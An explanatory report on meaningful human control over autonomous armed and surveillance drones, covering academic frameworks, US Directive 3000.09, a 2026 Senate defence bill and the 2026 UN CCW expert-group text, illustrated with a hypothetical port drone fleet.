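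The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the port, both the supplier's engineer and the operator could fail to meet this condition. The engineer may know that the recognition model misses dinghies but assume that the operator is looking out for them. The operator may know that their own name is in the log but assume that the software has found all the boats.

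Neither condition makes a system good. If a commander knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers but uses it for the advantage the attack will bring, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty of the result.

### Four properties for engineers

An engineer can't easily build "responsiveness to moral reasons" into a system. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on.

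- The system has explicit boundaries, which cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A port camera can zoom in on people on a yacht's deck, and somebody has to decide whether it may.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if its software treats the driver as being in charge while the driver thinks the software is.
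- People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to human decisions. People know at the time that they are responsible for a decision, and an investigator can later work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

The third property best explains what is wrong with the clicker's job. The port has given the clicker authority over 5,760 movements but the ability to judge very few of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but has lost the ability to use that authority and merely signs off an AI's recommendations.

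The table compares both operators against the main requirements, with a drone's trip as the counterpart of an attack. This comparison favors the port, since a trip to look at a boat is far less serious than an attack.

| Requirement | The clicker | The watcher |
|---|---|---|
| A positive human action each time (Article 36) | Met | Not met, because drones leave without one |
| An informed, conscious decision (Horowitz and Scharre) | Not met in five seconds | Met when setting the limits, if they fit the night's events |
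| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Met only where the software responds to the reasons by itself | Met for reasons that the limits cover or the watcher notices in time |
| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Not met | Met if the watcher knows what the software tends to miss |
| Ability to match authority (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues) | Not met | Met while the radio works and an order to hold can arrive in time |

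Approving each action is therefore not sufficient on any of these accounts. Only Article 36 makes it necessary, and Article 36 also requires information that the clicker has no time to absorb. The watcher can meet the other requirements without approving each action, but only under the conditions in the table. A watcher who set the limits carelessly or fell asleep would not have meaningful control either.

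### Does control have to sit with one person?

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof (2018) argues that "does the operator have control?" is the wrong question. Ekelhof spoke to more than 50 people with experience of military targeting, and describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

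Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the target. The pilot receives its description and coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and recommended weapons. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself. The pilot normally never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of the attack during the flight.

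On a strict reading, this pilot is in nearly the same position as the person with the light bulb, even though the aircraft has a human at the controls and the mission is ordinary. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control at many stages, and that we should examine whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. People at the port share control in the same way. The harbour master closes parts of the airspace, an engineer sets the alert threshold, and someone writes the limits before the operator starts work.

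People who want a human to decide each attack reply that planners can't foresee the circumstances of each one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Asaro and O'Connell insist on an operator who takes a "near-time decision" to start each attack. One reason, given by Article 36, is that the law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula sets that limit. Someone has to judge it for the particular target at a particular time.

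On the other side, Roorda holds that correct use of NATO's targeting procedures can be enough for meaningful control, because commanders would then send autonomous weapons only where they would behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens, but they doubt that commanders today would understand what they were releasing. A general would have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

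Ekelhof's case is weaker support for limits set in advance than it may seem. Several people shared the decision about the F-16's target, but they had examined that particular compound, and it was not going to move. A drone that chooses its own targets inside a marked area acts on a judgement that someone made about a category of target before any of the targets came into view. The case shows that the person who decides need not be the one who presses the switch, but not that people can decide about targets they haven't seen.

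How much this matters depends on what can change between the decision and the action. At the port, "never over the passenger terminal", decided at ten at night, will still be sensible at four in the morning, but "look at any boat near a tanker" may not be if the boat turns out to be a rescue launch pulling someone from the water. The port could keep the watcher's limits for predictable cases and have the drones wait for approval in the rest, provided the software can recognise a case the watcher didn't foresee.

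Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further than Ekelhof and propose replacing "control" with "command". A commander would state the purpose, the constraints and the desired result, and the machine would act on its own within those terms, as a junior officer does. They argue that direct control fails when an enemy jams the link, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They also argue that autonomy does not remove responsibility, because a series of human decisions always leads to a system's use.

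Their own assessment of how military principles apply to machines gives reason for caution. Of the six principles at the centre of their proposal, only acceptance of risk gets a plain "yes" for machines. Mutual trust gets a "no", and shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative each get "yes and no". A commander can trust a junior officer with a vague order largely because of the qualities that machines have only in part.

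### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" without a definition. Ekelhof's later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, says that nobody knows what it means in practice. Another complaint is that the phrase adds nothing. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* says that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather the information that definitions of the phrase call for.

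Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" accept that it began as a placeholder and propose ways to define it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* aims to define it precisely, based on ethical and legal concerns. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with swarms in crisis management, calls for human and institutional control over a mission's purpose, its boundaries, the classifications that matter morally, and what happens when a matter must be escalated.

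These lists address the criticism of vagueness fairly well, since a port could check its drones against any of them, but they don't specify how much of each item is enough. Measurement is also at an early stage. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found no established way to test directly whether drivers of partly automated cars have such control, so it combines questionnaires with records of behaviour. It tests this approach on cars that share the steering with the driver and cars that take turns steering with the driver.

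### The operator as a crumple zone

The campaign for meaningful control began partly because people feared that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre give the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of this "accountability gap". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the nearest person will be held responsible for all of the machine's mistakes.

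A person with little control over an automated system becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame and so protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so they had to judge it by a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

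When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention turned within days to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief suspected that Uber would not be at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

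People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that those accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. The operator is most likely to be blamed right after a dramatic accident, when little else is known.

An approval gate can make this worse. If drone 3 hits a crane, the log will contain the proposal, the time and the signed approval of the person who clicked. The port and its supplier can then say that a human authorised the flight. The same log could also help in that person's defence if it records that the preview was on the screen for two seconds and that another 719 proposals arrived in that hour. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla plan to have drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn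 signal. Such a click may make the driver look at the road, or it may mainly shift blame to the driver, and the design alone doesn't show which.

### Oversight as a licence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies on algorithms in courts, policing, welfare and other public services. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, though together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must not depend on it.

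Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do this job. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them, without proof that judges could spot the scores' mistakes. Agencies and suppliers can also shift responsibility to the official who made the final decision.

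Green wants institutions to provide the oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and submit the case for public review and approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, adding a human would not make it acceptable.

The evidence comes from offices and courtrooms, and some of it suggests that oversight can work. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So the argument doesn't show that oversight of drones must fail, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone relying on it. If the port wants to defend using a recognition model that misses dinghies by saying that "a person approves every flight", it should first have to show how often that person spots the dinghies the model misses.

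### Tests that the accounts share

Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: training and information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, reliable and predictable behaviour, and a framework for accountability. Counting the time to decide separately from the power to intervene gives five tests. Few accounts list all five, but most rely on each in some form.

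| Test | The question | How the port could check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the person know what the system is about to do, and what it tends to get wrong? | Ask operators which kinds of boat the recognition model misses |
| Time | Can the person reach a judgement before the action is beyond recall? | Compare the time each preview stays on the screen with the time a careful reader needs |
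| Power to refuse | Can the person say no, and will the vehicle obey? | Have operators refuse and recall flights during ordinary shifts, and record what the drones do |
| Predictable behaviour | Does the system do what the person had reason to expect? | Try the drones at night, in rain and with a weak radio link |
| Answerability | Can someone fairly be held to account for the result? | Name that person in advance, and check that they pass the other four tests |

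An operator who only clicks meets at most the third and fourth conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should carry more responsibility than they were able to exercise, so a name in the log is not enough to make that operator answerable.

The accounts still disagree about when a person must have the required knowledge and make the decision. Article 36 calls for both for each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept a person who knew enough and decided hours earlier, if the system still responds to the right reasons when it acts. That condition becomes harder to meet the more the situation can change in those hours.

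## How much human control is there over armed vehicles?

Governments that arm unmanned vehicles must decide when an attack needs a person's decision. The United States has a written policy on this, and the 128 states in a UN weapons convention agreed on a common text in September 2026. Both call for human judgement, but neither bans every weapon that chooses its own targets. Armed forces can therefore either have a person approve each attack or set limits in advance, and outsiders rarely know which they have chosen.

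### Three classes of weapon

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies a weapon by what a person still decides once the weapon is active. Suppose a navy operator has four armed drones over a strait and expects an attack by small boats.

| Class | What the person decides | Over the strait |
|---|---|---|
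| Semi-autonomous | Which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, to attack | The operator marks one boat on the screen, and a drone homes in on it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | When to activate the weapon, and whether to stop it | The drones attack any boat of a listed type in a marked area, and the operator can call them off |
| Autonomous without supervision | When and where to activate the weapon | The drones do the same, but the operator can't call them off |

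A supervised weapon is formally a kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and attack targets without further input. Unlike other autonomous weapons, it lets an operator step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The drones count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which boats to attack, even if the drones find, track, identify and rank the boats, choose when to fire and steer themselves to the target. The definition is met even when the operator approves whichever boat the software ranks first without studying the video.

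The operator may also choose several boats at once. A particular flotilla counts as a "specific target group", but a type of boat doesn't. Drones ordered to attack the five boats now rounding the headland are semi-autonomous weapons. They would be autonomous if ordered to attack any boat of the same model, because they would then select which boats fit.

The class of some weapons depends on how crews use them. A missile that searches for its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when its sensor switches on. Avoiding other vessels is harder in a strait full of fishing boats than on an empty sea.

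### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or when the judgement must be made. A commander of drones over the strait could exercise it by choosing the area, the hours and the type of boat, and then let the drones attack without further approval.

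The directive requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before it continues. As with the standing grant at the port, the weapon needs further approval only to go beyond the limits of its permission. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that approval, so it must break off if it can't stay within its limits.

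The screen must clearly show which actions the operator needs to perform, which the system will perform, and the system's status. It must also give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official described the policy differently, saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is true if the loop includes the decision to activate the weapon, but a human need not be involved in each attack. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further intervention once activated, and it explains how to get permission to build them.

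### Approval for the weapon instead of the attack

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon goes through another review before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

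The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. Before the weapon enters service, they also want results from realistic tests, proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and trained operators. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, its targets or where the military will use it can require a new review.

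This is a serious check on the design, but it happens long before any attack. Three officials can establish that an operator would be able to judge a target, but not that the operator over the strait will have the time or make the effort to do it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode. They also include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Missile-defense batteries such as the Patriot fit this description. The exemption looks generous after the mistaken shootdowns of 2003, but the argument for it is that an incoming missile may leave no time for a slower response.

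Another exemption, relevant to mixed fleets, covers supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles from attack, again by engaging equipment. The senior review therefore wouldn't apply if the navy added an escort drone to fire on hostile drones approaching the other four. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The US Department of Defense similarly defines reducing failures as bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. The definition expressly excludes avoiding all risk by never attacking.

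All of these rules are being revised. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS reported that the deadline is early September. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and helped write the 2015 list of requirements for meaningful control, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

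That trust is reasonable about reliability, because militaries do not want drones that attack their own ships. But a weapon can hit what its makers designed it to hit without anyone having judged whether a particular boat was a lawful target at the time. Horowitz himself thinks Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

### What the defence bill would add

Congress has begun to try. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, into a legal duty. According to Liang, it would also require that weapons:

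- allow human operators to supervise them, and give them a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible
- supply their controllers with enough monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

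Liang presents the list as an attempt to spell out what human judgement requires, while NOTUS finds that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would look like. Both views are fair, since the list describes features of the machine, and a weapon could have all of them while its operator approves each target after half a second. The record of target selection may be the most useful item, because it would let an investigator see what the software offered the operator.

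The requirement for supervision could also be a problem for drones built to fly through jamming. If supervision must be possible throughout an attack, a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its link would not meet the requirement. The clause changes little if supervision at launch is enough.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, would do the testing. The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so it is meant to put conditions on autonomous weapons, not to slow them down.

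The House Armed Services Committee approved a sparser version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but let it decide the details. By the summer both texts had passed only their committees, and Liang said it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate clauses. The human-judgement rule remains a policy until Congress passes them.

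### What 128 states agreed to call an autonomous weapon

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Over three years, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement whose legal force would be decided later. The group worked by consensus, so one objecting state could hold up the whole text.

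It adopted its final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September 2026. Some accounts give the date as 5 September, because the talks ran past midnight. A United Nations transcript of that day's meeting records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposing to "stop the clock". (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, and they are not official records.)

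Paragraph 25 of the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of that paragraph. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A particular formation counts as a specific group of targets if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have picked it out. If they have only named a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still falls under the description.

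For the boats in the strait, this makes the same distinction as the American directive, between "those five" and "any of that model". But the two texts can classify the same drone differently. Suppose a drone's software could choose its own targets, but its makers intend it to attack only boats that an operator has marked. It is semi-autonomous and exempt from review under the directive, but the chair's reading of paragraph 25 makes it an autonomous weapon because it is able to choose targets.

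The chair's version is harder to evade by describing the product differently, but it is also harder to apply. An inspector can read a manual to learn what a drone is for, but would have to examine the software to learn what else it can do, and an update could quickly change that.

### Control, judgement and the order of the words

The longest arguments in the last week were about how people should control such weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records one afternoon of these arguments. Earlier drafts had called for "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgment".

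Several states thought the reversal mattered. Israel supported it because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Pakistan objected that the new phrase attaches "human" only to "judgment", so a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Norway called the change a major concession but was willing to consider it if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

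Hardly anyone in that debate asked for a person to steer the weapon or approve every shot. The Red Cross said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Over the strait, that could mean limiting the weapon to a small enough area and a short enough time that people know which boats are likely to be there.

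The main disagreement was over what control people must keep after the drones have set off. One version of the text said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will be lawful. Norway read this to mean that a decision before activation is enough. It objected that the law also requires constant care during an attack, including a fresh assessment when circumstances change. If a ferry enters the strait, for example, someone may have to reconsider the attack, which only helps if they can still communicate with the drones.

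Pakistan made a related point by distinguishing a commander's care from the capacity to limit what the weapon does next. A commander could satisfy a rule that requires only care and still be unable to do anything about the ferry.

Ireland proposed wording under which people would keep the capacity to apply their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that, in practice, incoming threats can reach an air defence system within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the wording requires a person to be able to act on a judgement at the moment the law requires one, but doesn't require constant control. This answers Singapore's objection if no new judgement is due in those few seconds, but not if one is due and nobody has time to make it, which was roughly the Patriot crews' position.

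### What the drafts listed

The most concrete part of the drafts was a list of measures that states should take to keep control. The table lists the measures from the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and shows how they would apply to the strait. The group did not adopt them in this form.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Over the strait |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations | A named commander decides whether an attack on the boats would be lawful |
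| Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements | Attack boats only, for two hours, inside the marked area, and no more than three attacks |
| No significant change by the weapon to its mission parameters without human intervention | The drones can't extend the area because the boats have moved |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | The operator can switch the drones off, or they disable themselves after two hours |
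| A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | The marked area leaves out the ferry route and the fishing harbour |

The limit on the number of engagements comes closest to an approval gate. Norway said this limit was meant to require some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of attacks. A limit of one would require a person to approve every attack, while a limit of three would give the operator of the drones over the strait a chance to notice after the third boat that something had gone wrong. A limit on time or area gives no such chance, because four drones could destroy many boats in a small area within two hours.

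By the final week the chair's text no longer mentioned the number, on the grounds that the "scale" of an operation already included it. The Red Cross, Norway and Nigeria wanted it put back, and the Red Cross said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt did too.

Israel wanted to weaken the rule on mission parameters so that it would forbid only changes that break the law. Under the December wording, drones would need a person's permission to follow the boats beyond the marked area, whereas Israel's wording would let them follow as long as the result was lawful. The software would presumably have to judge whether it was.

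States also disagreed about how much the list required of them. Israel read it as a set of examples that may help in some situations, and said that South Korea, the United States and others shared this reading. The Red Cross regarded the measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. It pointed out that the list gives no figure for the size of an area or the length of a mission. A state could therefore accept every item and still set limits too wide to restrict anything.

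### What the experts adopted and what they cut

The adopted report does require human control. The chair summarised the requirement at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the chair, control and human judgement are needed to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law applicable in armed conflict, and the report specifies how people exercise that control and judgement and which measures are relevant. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

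"Paragraph 36" can refer to different parts of the text because the numbering changed as the chair removed material. When Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36, that paragraph held the general statement that human control is needed. The list of measures had probably become paragraph 36 by the hours before the adoption, when Türkiye spoke of a paragraph 36D on mission parameters.

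Türkiye's statement is also the best evidence of how much the rule on mission parameters allows. Türkiye understood 36D to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. On this reading, a drone over the strait could dodge a missile or choose a new route without further human approval. Neither the chair's summary nor the Human Rights Watch account covers the list item by item, so neither shows whether the limit on engagements was restored.

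They do show much of what disappeared. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version:

- drops references to the design and development of the weapons
- refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, where earlier drafts referred to all international law
- omits ethical considerations
- omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but doesn't say which country was responsible for each cut. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", seems slightly wider than the organisation's description. Norway had argued during the talks that similar American wording would still cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

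The loss of predictability and traceability probably matters most for human control. An operator who sets limits in advance needs to predict what the drones will do within them, and an investigator needs to trace an attack back to a decision. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects may restore some predictability, but it barely addresses traceability.

The chair himself removed a paragraph from the December draft that said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

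The whole text is non-binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes. It is valuable because Russia, the United States and Austria all let it pass, and because it gives later negotiators a starting point.

### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, then had to decide what to do with the text. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia blocked the agenda at the start by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported the demand.

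Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but early on 21 November the conference agreed instead that states would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty is still possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

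By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members supported negotiating a treaty, and in October 163 states backed a similar call in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also believes autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

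Austria also holds that people must stay in control, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the law will fragment if every state interprets control for itself. This is a real concern. In the strait, one navy could require an operator to mark each boat, while another could approve attacks on any boat in a large area for a week, and both could say that they had human control. Austria also told the meeting that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions.

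The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to draft them, according to IBTimes UK. In September it had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement. The Los Angeles Times reports that the United States and Russia took their positions because they want more freedom to develop such weapons. The American position also fits the directive, which already lets the Pentagon decide what level of judgement is appropriate. A binding list of measures could limit that discretion.

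Türkiye joined the September consensus but put two conditions on record: the text must create no new legal duties, and references to control must not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and it didn't want to accept those rules indirectly. It also wanted to protect research and industry, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

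The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It argues that the user of such a weapon may be unable to foresee or limit its effects, whereas a bullet follows a predictable path. After the conference, it said that states had missed an opportunity.

### Who picks the target in practice

Such rules are hard to compare with what armies do. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. A video of a drone hitting a vehicle, for example, doesn't show whether an operator chose the vehicle, approved the software's choice or had already lost contact with the drone.

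Sources disagree on whether autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK cites a news agency report in which experts say there is no evidence yet that anyone uses fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports that such weapons are already on the battlefield, and Panama's delegate in Geneva stated this as fact.

Part of the contradiction comes from the word "fully". Under the American directive, a missile defence battery that fires by itself while its crew watches is an autonomous weapon, and many countries have had such systems for years. Experts who see no evidence presumably mean something else, such as a drone that hunts for people or vehicles and that nobody can stop. There is much less public evidence of weapons like that.

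With Pasika, a Ukrainian system, the operator picks the target and orders the waiting drones to strike. That makes it semi-autonomous in the directive's terms, with a person in the loop for the attack. The evidence is a press account of how the system is meant to work. It doesn't show how long operators look before they give the order, or what the drones do if jamming cuts them off from the operator while they circle.

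Swarmer says it has tested large groups, and it has reportedly succeeded with one operator, a scout drone and two bombers, but it is unclear from either account who picked the targets or who released the bombs. The scout might have sent back a picture, the operator marked a position, and a bomber dropped its load there, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. With the same number of operators and drones, the operator might instead have marked an area and left the three drones to find targets in it and divide the work, which would make the weapon autonomous.

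Claims of greater autonomy, such as the unconfirmed Ukrainian account of ten drones that cut their own link, tend to have weaker support. Makers of such systems have reason to exaggerate what their software can do, because autonomy helps sell it. They also have reason to stress the operator's role when speaking to governments or the public, as the two descriptions of the Altius showed. Their statements are useful for learning what a system is supposed to do, but they are weak evidence of what happened in a particular attack.

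A person can also approve a strike based on bad information. In the war with Iran, the American military used AI models to help identify likely targets. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people can share that work, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't say that an AI model chose the school. Whoever approved the strike would have needed a source other than the label to discover the mistake.

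Better evidence would have to come from the logs of individual attacks. The Senate's draft would require American weapons to keep some of this data, but that would help outsiders only if the Pentagon released some of the records or let an independent body examine them.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The US Senate committee's draft would create a robotics and autonomous systems command within the military. It would be responsible for preparing forces, joint training, making different systems work together, and developing doctrine (the military's accepted way of doing things). According to Liang, it would also handle the use of these systems in operations, through the other combatant commands.

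The published description of the new command's duties contains no separate rule on human control, but the 2023 directive would apply to it, as it does to every part of the Pentagon. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in the way its designers, testers and reviewers intended, and bars them from modifying an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without specific approval. If the command wanted to let drones built to attack marked targets choose their own targets, it would need the senior review or a waiver.

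The command's influence would probably come through doctrine and training. The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" open, so the people who write the manuals will have to turn the phrase into instructions for an operator directing drones over a strait. The instructions must specify how large the marked area may be, how many boats the drones may attack before they need approval again, and what the drones do when the link fails.

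## What does human control mean for surveillance drones?

The rules for armed drones are about who decides on an attack. The port's drones don't attack anyone, but they can still harm people. Suppose drone 3 flies an approved route to berth 4 and returns safely. On the way, its camera stays pointed at a family having dinner on a yacht, software identifies the parents by their faces, and the port keeps the video for a year. The operator approved every movement of the drone, but the harm came from the filming, identification and storage, which those approvals didn't cover.

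Rules on weapons mostly don't cover harm from surveillance. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not a person flies them, and any other system that isn't a weapon. It therefore covers neither an army's unarmed scout drone nor the port's drones. The UN talks covered only lethal weapons.

Human control of a surveillance drone has to continue after it lands, because an order to hold doesn't erase what the camera has already recorded. The port can still delete the recording, provided nobody has copied it.

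Some of the harm can occur even when nobody makes a mistake. The European Commission's *Recital 32*, which explains part of the EU's AI law, warns that live face recognition by police in public places can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. A crowd outside the passenger terminal could feel this even if a careful person approved every search. An approval gate can protect individuals in the crowd from a wrong decision, but someone senior to the operator should decide whether to scan the crowd at all before the drones take off.

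### Seven decisions at the port

A surveillance flight involves at least seven decisions that a person could make. The table shows what the operator might see when approving each one, and what would happen if they didn't respond.

| Decision | What the screen shows | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | "Drone 2, perimeter fence, until 02:30, camera on from take-off" | The drone stays on the ground |
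| Point the camera | The area the camera would cover, with yacht decks and cabin windows shaded | The camera stays on the fence |
| Follow a person | A still picture with a box around the person, the reason, and a limit of three minutes | The drone keeps to its route |
| Run face or number-plate recognition | The list to search, its purpose and length, the area and the end time | The software identifies nobody |
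| Raise an alert | The drone's picture beside the one on the list | Nobody receives the alert |
| Send a patrol | The evidence, and the exact message the patrol will receive | The patrol stays where it is |
| Keep the recording | The clip, the reason for keeping it and a deletion date | The software deletes the clip on schedule |

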